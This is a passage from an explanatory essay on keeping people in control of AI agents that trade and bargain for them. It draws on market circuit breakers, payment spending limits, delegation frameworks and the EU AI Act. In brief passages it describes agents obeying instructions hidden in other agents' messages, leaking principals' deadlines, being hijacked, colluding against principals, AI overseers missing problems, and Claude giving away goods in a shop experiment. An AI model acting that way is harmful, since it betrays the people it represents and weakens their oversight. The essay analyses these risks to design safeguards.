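Nobody could follow the crash while it was happening. Regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and their full report on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash (SEC, 2010). That report left out Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015, US authorities charged him with placing large deceptive orders that had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

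### Circuit breakers and broker checks

US exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large fall. It did not trigger because it required a 10% drop in the Dow, and the index fell by about 9%. The SEC then approved tighter halts and made brokers check orders before they reach an exchange.

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| **Market-wide circuit breaker** | Halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. |
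| **Limits on individual shares** | Block trades too far from a share's average price over the past five minutes, typically 5% for large companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. |
| **Broker risk checks** | Automatically reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. |

The market-wide halt has worked fairly well. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Prices still fell further over the month, but the halts aren't meant to prevent that.

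The limits on individual shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The pauses added to the confusion because traders struggled to price a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading. The exchanges later revised the rules.

Broker checks have failed at least twice in ways that resemble the problems people have with AI agents. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital reactivated old code. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent over 4 million orders to the market and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before trading opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

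In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million worth of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's automatic checks blocked $255 billion of it, more than half. A pop-up listed 711 warnings about the rest but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader dismissed it. The bank's program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The human check failed much as it did for the Claude Code testers who approved dangerous commands.

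These safeguards restored some control over markets without requiring anyone to understand a crash in time to intervene. A halt needs only a price and a threshold, and people can find the cause later. Baronchelli also sees an advantage in how markets divide authority between institutions. An exchange can pause trading, a broker can block an order, and a regulator can investigate both of them.

But a circuit breaker detects only sudden moves, so it would miss a petrol margin that rose gradually over a year or a slow rise in the price of used bicycles.

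### A $23.7 million book

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones started at $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Two sellers' programs were setting their prices based on each other's. One charged 99.83% of its competitor's price and the other 127%, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011).

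Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27. At that rate, a price of $2 million passes $23 million within eleven rounds. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when one of the sellers noticed and lowered it.

Both sellers could still have stopped the loop at any time, but they had lost track of it because they weren't watching. A maximum price in either program would have prevented it. The mistake was harmless because the price was absurdly high. If the two rules had settled at $60 for a book worth $45, buyers might have paid and nobody would have written about it.

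### Do investors use a vote when they get one?

Index funds are less automated than the other examples, but they show how many people use a right to direct decisions made on their behalf. An index fund buys shares in every company in an index, so its purchases largely follow a formula. Investors provide the money, but the fund manager votes at shareholder meetings on matters such as directors and executive pay, often with advice from specialist firms.

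Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers, launched a scheme called Investor Choice in 2023. Investors choose one of several voting policies, such as following the recommendations of each company's board, and Vanguard votes their share of the fund accordingly. If they don't choose a policy, Vanguard's own staff decide how to vote.

Few investors have used it. By July 2025, more than 82,000 had chosen a policy, and they accounted for nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion in eligible assets, according to Vanguard (2025). That is about 3.4%, though more than triple the previous year's level.

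In a report that October, Vanguard (2025) expected participation to pass 10%. That is a share of clients, not of money, and it includes only those who hold the funds directly in Vanguard brokerage accounts. In the 2024 pilot, people who invested directly with Vanguard were about twice as likely to take part as those who invested through other firms, so convenience probably matters. Vanguard (2026) reports a further significant increase in participation as the scheme expanded to about 22 million eligible investors.

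Low participation doesn't necessarily mean people don't care. The Vanguard 500 Index Fund, which was due to join the scheme in 2026, held about $1.4 trillion across its two main share classes, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). Someone with $20,000 in it directs about one seventy-millionth of the fund's votes, and the fund owns only a small part of each company. It is reasonable to ignore a choice with so little effect, and some investors may be happy with how Vanguard votes.

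No policy attracted more than 35% of those who did choose, so Vanguard's default can't match everyone's views. It still determines how votes are cast for most of the money.

The bicycle seller has a much better reason to set her own agent's minimum price, because she gets the whole benefit. Her position would be closer to the Vanguard investor's if a marketplace let its users vote on how agents may bargain. Most users would probably ignore the vote, and whoever wrote the default rules would keep most of the influence.

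### Where the comparison fails

Pricing and trading programs do much narrower jobs than AI agents. A petrol station's software sets a few prices, and the fund's program in the Flash Crash sold one kind of contract. An AI agent may negotiate over a bicycle and then a tenancy, and it may reveal its principal's deadline or obey instructions hidden in someone else's message. A sudden fall in price can trigger a circuit breaker, but there is no single number to monitor that would reveal thousands of agents giving away their principals' secrets.

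The principals in these markets are also mostly professionals. Knight and Citigroup had technical staff and legal duties to control their orders, and they still missed plain warnings. A household has no risk department. But a bicycle sale doesn't depend on milliseconds, so a marketplace could give the seller an hour to reconsider with little disruption, which a share exchange couldn't do for every trade.

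Germany has a government unit that collects fuel prices, and the United States has regulators for shares and futures. Nobody has a similar duty to watch used bicycle prices across every website, so a harmful pattern there could last much longer.

Those regulators also had unusually good records. Assad and colleagues could study margins at nearly every station in the country because the law required stations to report their prices. After the Flash Crash, investigators could reconstruct trades second by second, though it took them months to combine records from different sources. The SEC later ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single database of orders and trades, and firms began reporting to it in 2020. When two AI agents haggle over a bicycle, the log may belong to two companies that have no duty to keep or share it. If someone is allowed to read it, such a log could be more informative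 than a share-trading record because the agents bargain in ordinary language.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, finds no public guide that turns the duties of algorithmic traders into controls an auditor could check in an AI agent. The study also leaves open how to cancel an agent's authority across every service it uses in time to stop a chain reaction. In 2010 a five-second pause at one exchange was enough to halt the fall in futures prices, but an AI agent may be active on dozens of services that have no shared way to stop it.

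## Rules and designs meant to keep people in charge of their agents

Like circuit breakers, the simplest proposals for AI agents rely on a fixed limit, which the principal sets in advance. Others try to make agents consult people at the right moments, and still others would redesign the markets where agents interact. The table sorts the proposals by the part of oversight they would restore.

| | One person's own dealings | The collective outcome |
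|---|---|---|
| **Following** | Interfaces that help a principal catch up; tests of whether an agent has understood its client | Tamper-proof records of all trades; AI overseers that flag unusual activity |
| **Steering** | Spending limits, signed mandates, requests for approval, freezes | Auctions with equal budgets, barriers around agent markets, powers divided between institutions |

Steering one's own dealings has the most detailed designs, probably because a limit is easy to program.

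### A purchase that crosses a limit

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system in which an agent can't pay anyone directly from its principal's digital wallet. The agent sends a request to a separate program, which holds the wallet's keys and signs a payment only if it passes eight checks. These cover the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the payment network, the type of transaction, whether the agent has paid anyone under this policy before, the balance left over, and total spending per day, week and month.

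Suppose the bicycle seller now wants to buy another bicycle, and her agent has already made its first payment. She uses the limits from Wang's planned test, given here in pounds. Her agent may spend up to £100 per payment and £500 per day, only between 9 am and 9 pm, and may pay only ten approved recipients.

1. At 8.40 pm, her agent agrees to buy a bicycle for £120 and asks to pay.
2. The amount is over £100, so the program signs nothing. It sends the request to her phone with the reason and a 30-minute deadline.
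3. She can approve, reject or change the payment. If she approves it, the program sets aside £120 of the day's budget before signing, so the agent can't spend the same money twice.
4. If she hasn't answered by 9.10 pm, the request expires. She keeps her money but may lose the bicycle, and if the offer lasts only 15 minutes she loses it at 8.55.

To raise the limit itself, she would have to confirm with a fingerprint or face scan.

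A cheaper bicycle would have caused the same delay, because a private seller is unlikely to be one of her ten approved recipients. Such a list suits someone who buys from the same shops every week. To buy second-hand goods, she must either answer a request each time or drop the list and lose its protection.

The limits cap her losses even if she never looks at her phone. A hijacked agent could make five £100 payments to approved recipients within seconds of 9 am, but it couldn't spend more that day, or more than £2,000 that week. However, the checks can't detect a bad deal. If the agent pays an approved shop £95 for a helmet that costs £60 elsewhere, the payment passes all eight.

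Wang has not yet reported how well the system works. The target is to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically while stopping or querying at most 5% of legitimate ones. The planned test uses 1,500 synthetic requests, of which 1,000 are unauthorised. About 950 of these break a rule that the program checks, and all 500 legitimate requests obey the rules, so software that works as specified should come close to both targets. The other 50 or so unauthorised requests are harder to catch because each is acceptable on its own and only the pattern is suspicious. The test won't measure how often people's legitimate purchases break their own rules, as the £120 bicycle did.

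The 90% target is also hard to interpret. The published algorithm either approves a payment or sends it to the principal, so it is unclear what would count as an automatic block. If most attacks are sent to her phone for approval, she faces approval fatigue again. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, and acknowledges that the system doesn't yet limit how many can be sent.

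Even a 5% query rate could be too high for some users. A household whose agent makes 40 payments a week would get two queries a week. The small trader with 200 deals a day would get ten a day, which at three minutes each would fill the half-hour available for checking. With 2,000 deals a day, the queries alone would take five hours.

All of this assumes the agent has no other way to pay. If the buyer has also saved her card details in the agent's browser, the limits don't apply to the card. The system also checks each agent separately, so it can't detect a buyer's agent and a seller's agent working together against their principals.

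### When an agent should ask

A fixed spending limit treats a £120 bicycle and a £120 train ticket alike, although one may be much easier to return. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that oversight should depend on features of the task, such as how much harm a failure would do, how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email therefore needs stricter control than drafting one. According to Wang's summary of their framework, permissions come in tiers, and an agent gets more permissions as trust in it grows.

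An invented example shows how such a rule might work. Suppose that interrupting the buyer takes 20p worth of her attention and carries a one in ten chance of losing a bargain worth £20 to her, for a total expected cost of £2.20. If there is a 5% chance that the £120 bicycle is the wrong size and can't be returned, the expected loss is £6. If she would spot half of such mistakes, asking her saves £3 on average, which is more than the interruption costs. For a £10 grocery order with the same risk, asking saves only 25p, which is less than the interruption costs.

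Chains of agents make it harder for an agent to know when to ask its user. *Intelligent AI Delegation* defines delegation as passing on authority and responsibility along with the work, so it has to be clear who is accountable for the outcome. Suppose the bicycle seller tells her agent she wants the bicycle gone by Sunday. Her agent hires a second agent to write the listing and passes the instruction on. The second agent writes "must sell by Sunday", so every buyer can see that she is in a hurry, even though neither agent has broken a rule.

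Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero explain such failures with the "zone of indifference", a term from management research for the instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. As delegation chains get longer, agents with a wide zone pass small misunderstandings along. They propose "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and then challenge it or ask a person to confirm it.

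This could catch problems that a spending limit can't, but it leaves the decision to ask with an agent that may have misunderstood. It makes sense to use fixed rules for large or irreversible actions and the agent's judgement for the rest. The framework is conceptual, and Wang notes that putting it into practice remains an open challenge.

The Financial Times reported in October that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid" (cited in Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). The company has also explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. These details come from one person close to the company, and Anthropic declined to comment.

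A signed mandate would help settle disputes about what the principal had authorised, but only if it covered the disputed point. For example, a seller's instruction of "at least £160, gone by Sunday" leaves unclear whether the agent may tell a buyer about the Sunday deadline.

Asking at the right moment helps only if the person is able to answer well. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important points and design interfaces that help people catch up on what is happening. Organisations that use agents should rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. For example, software could ask the trader to choose a supplier for one order in twenty before it reveals the agent's choice. This would keep the trader in practice and counter the tendency to agree with the first recommendation they see.

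These ideas are plausible because they draw on decades of research into other kinds of automation, but it is uncertain how well they would work with AI agents. Rotation also needs several trained overseers, which a company may have but the bicycle seller does not.

### Rules for bargaining

Bargaining fairly, which Anthropic has discussed with law firms, might leave principals worse off. Project Swap, the company's book-trading experiment with 201 employees, offers some evidence of how much. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved results by about six times as much.

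Principals might therefore lose very little from a rule against ruthless bargaining. But swapping free books with colleagues is an easy case, because people have different tastes and both sides can gain. When agents negotiate a wage, each extra pound for the worker is a pound less for the employer, so principals would probably lose more from restraint.

Anthropic's researchers also compare agents with human intermediaries. US stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients, since the agents in Project Swap often misjudged which books people preferred. A certifying body would have to decide how well an agent must know its client. Certification could help people choose an agent, since they can hardly judge one from their own results.

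### Who is bound by the deal

The law generally holds people to deals their software makes. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. The bicycle seller can't escape a sale just because she never read the messages.

The outcome is less clear if her agent ignores her minimum of £160 and sells for £150. When a human agent exceeds instructions, courts often hold the principal to the deal if she gave the other side reason to believe the agent had authority. If courts treat AI agents the same way, the seller would have to hand over the bicycle and try to recover the £10 from the company that supplied the agent.

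Showing buyers the signed mandate would prevent the dispute but also reveal her minimum price. Cryptography might solve this problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In the paper's example, a buyer's agent proves that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget. A seller's agent could similarly prove that £185 is within its authority. But the proof wouldn't help if another agent tricked the seller's agent into stating the minimum in an ordinary message.

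Authority to act for someone also differs from permission to enter a particular website, which is the issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity. An analysis in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, proposes that the user's delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, while the platform's permission should determine where it may act. Agents would have to identify themselves, as Amazon argues they must. Under this proposal, a platform would have to recognise that an authorised agent represents its user, but could still refuse it entry.

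The people held responsible for an agent's results also have to be able to change them. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* suggests that agents may require rules that hold people accountable both for the intent they give an agent and for how the technology carries it out. The bicycle seller decides the intent by setting her minimum price and deadline. She has almost no control over whether the agent can resist a trick, so it makes more sense to hold its developer responsible for that.

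### Article 14 and the stop button

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to over-reliance, and intervene, override or reverse what the system does. Article 14 also mentions a stop button or similar procedure.

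The duty covers much less than universal delegation would require. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within eight listed areas, such as education, recruitment and the administration of justice. The duty would therefore apply to an employer's agent that screens applicants, but probably not to an agent that sells someone's used bicycle. Even in recruitment, the overseer would normally work for the employer, so Article 14 doesn't give the applicant a way to stop the agent.

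It also doesn't apply yet. An amendment that governments approved in June 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people. The Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, its risks stay fairly stable and each company's role is clear. But an agent can take on new tools and tasks after release. One company may supply the model, another may supply the agent and a third may put it to work, so responsibility is divided and each may lack information the others have.

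Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and the shop lost money. A later version with better oversight tools, including a second agent as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic. But at the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

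Somebody could have switched Claude off at any time, but that helps only if a person knows when to do it. The right moment is hard to recognize because a single discount looks like ordinary business, and the problem becomes clear only after many of them.

Reversing the damage can be harder still. In Wang's payment system, the principal can immediately freeze an agent so that it can't sign any more payments. But the freeze doesn't recall payments the agent has already signed and released, or money it has placed in escrow, where a third party or program holds it until both sides deliver. The principal must also separately cancel any spending allowances the agent has granted to others. If the bicycle buyer has already resold the bicycle, undoing the first sale would harm the new owner, who did nothing wrong. A rollback also can't undo the disclosure of the seller's deadline to a buyer's agent.

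Stop buttons and rollbacks are most useful when there is a delay before an agent's action becomes final. A bank that holds a large payment until the next morning gives the principal time to notice a mistake and cancel the payment.

### Designing the market

Stopping one agent does not control prices across a city. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, looks at how to design markets of agents. It classifies these markets by whether someone planned them (intentional) or they grew out of widespread adoption (emergent), and by how easily money and problems pass between them and the rest of the economy (permeable or impermeable). The examples in the table are illustrative.

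| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | People gradually send agents into the shops and marketplaces they already use | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is awkward |
| **Intentional** | A city sets up a market where residents' agents book real services, with limits on what can pass in and out | Researchers run a closed trial with test money |

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues think current trends lead to an unplanned agent economy that is open to the human one, so a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. A separate currency for agents could slow the spread, especially if people supervised its exchange for ordinary money. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy things that people want. No single person or company controls how open the agent economy is, so agreeing on a barrier is a collective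 action problem.

They also propose auctions, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair distribution. Each person's agent gets the same amount of virtual currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power or data access. The result is fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for two hotel rooms. The beach room is worth 60 credits more than the city room to Ana and 35 more to Ben. Ana's agent wins the beach room for 45, leaving her with 55 credits, and Ben's gets the city room for 5, leaving him with 95. If they swapped rooms and remaining credits, Ana would gain 40 credits but lose the room she values by 60 more, so she doesn't envy Ben. Ben would get a room he values by 35 more but lose 40 credits,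 so he doesn't envy Ana.

But if Ana has a weak agent that pays 80 for the same room, she has only 20 credits left. Swapping with Ben would now bring her 75, so the result fails the test even though both started with the same budget. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and equal budgets didn't protect people with the weaker model in Project Deal either. The auction also leaves out anyone without an agent, unless a separate arrangement represents them.

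The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid virtual money for the chance to contribute to a task, without a central controller. This shows that agents can divide up work by auction, but not that the auctions would be fair to the people the agents represent.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of everyday supervision. AI overseers watch the market in real time and flag suspicious activity. Automated adjudicators can then freeze an account or transaction while they gather evidence. Human experts decide only the hardest or most important cases, using tamper-proof records of what each agent did. Like a circuit breaker, this system might contain a sudden crash but would probably miss a slow rise in prices. The AI overseers may also miss the same problems as the agents they watch.

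The team also wants the law to treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, like a company. This could work if one business ran the group and had money to pay damages. But if thousands of sellers' agents drift towards the same high price, the group has no manager or money of its own, and it may be unclear which agents belong to it. The proposals are still theoretical, and the team recommends starting with small supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's energy use.

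### Dividing the powers

Baronchelli asks who should have authority over the terms that emerge between agents. Hobbes proposed a single sovereign to end disorder, but Baronchelli thinks a few platforms are more likely to become sovereigns, each tightly controlling its own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers dividing powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. His test is whether a person harmed by an outcome many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it.

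For used bicycles, this might mean that each marketplace could suspend an agent, a consumer organisation could send test agents to compare prices, and the competition authority could demand records from every marketplace and order changes. An ombudsman could hear the seller's complaint without making her work out which company was at fault.

Such a system could correct a price that no individual can change, without giving one platform or regulator control over everything. But dividing powers can also leave gaps. Authority over AI is already divided among many bodies, in what Tech Policy Press describes as a patchwork without a clear centre. The new system would have to assign each necessary power clearly, including the power to act across platforms. Even then, officials would need to know what a better outcome looks like, and Germany's noon rule for petrol prices shows that a clear power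 to intervene doesn't guarantee lower prices.

### Does oversight defeat the purpose?

People delegate to save time, so an agent that keeps asking for approval may seem pointless. Checking each of the trader's deals could take longer than making them without an agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* accepts that, for high-stakes work, the cost of monitoring an AI agent may sometimes make a human delegate cheaper.

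This is a good argument against checking everything, but not against oversight in general. The bicycle seller might spend two minutes setting a minimum price and one minute approving the sale, and still save an evening of haggling. If a task needs so much checking that an agent saves no time, the agent was probably never worth using, and skipping the checks only hides that.

Some oversight may make people more willing to delegate. In the survey for the UK's financial regulator, more adults were willing to use AI that asks permission each time than AI that acts alone. People may tire of the requests over time, but many seem to want at least the option to refuse.

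Competition is a more serious difficulty, because when offers expire after 15 minutes, a seller who stops to approve each one loses buyers. She can't fix this with her own agent's settings, but a marketplace could require every offer to stay open until the next morning. She would then have time to review them, and no buyer's agent could gain an advantage by rushing her. Buyers in a hurry might move to a faster marketplace, so the rule would work best if it applied to every marketplace.
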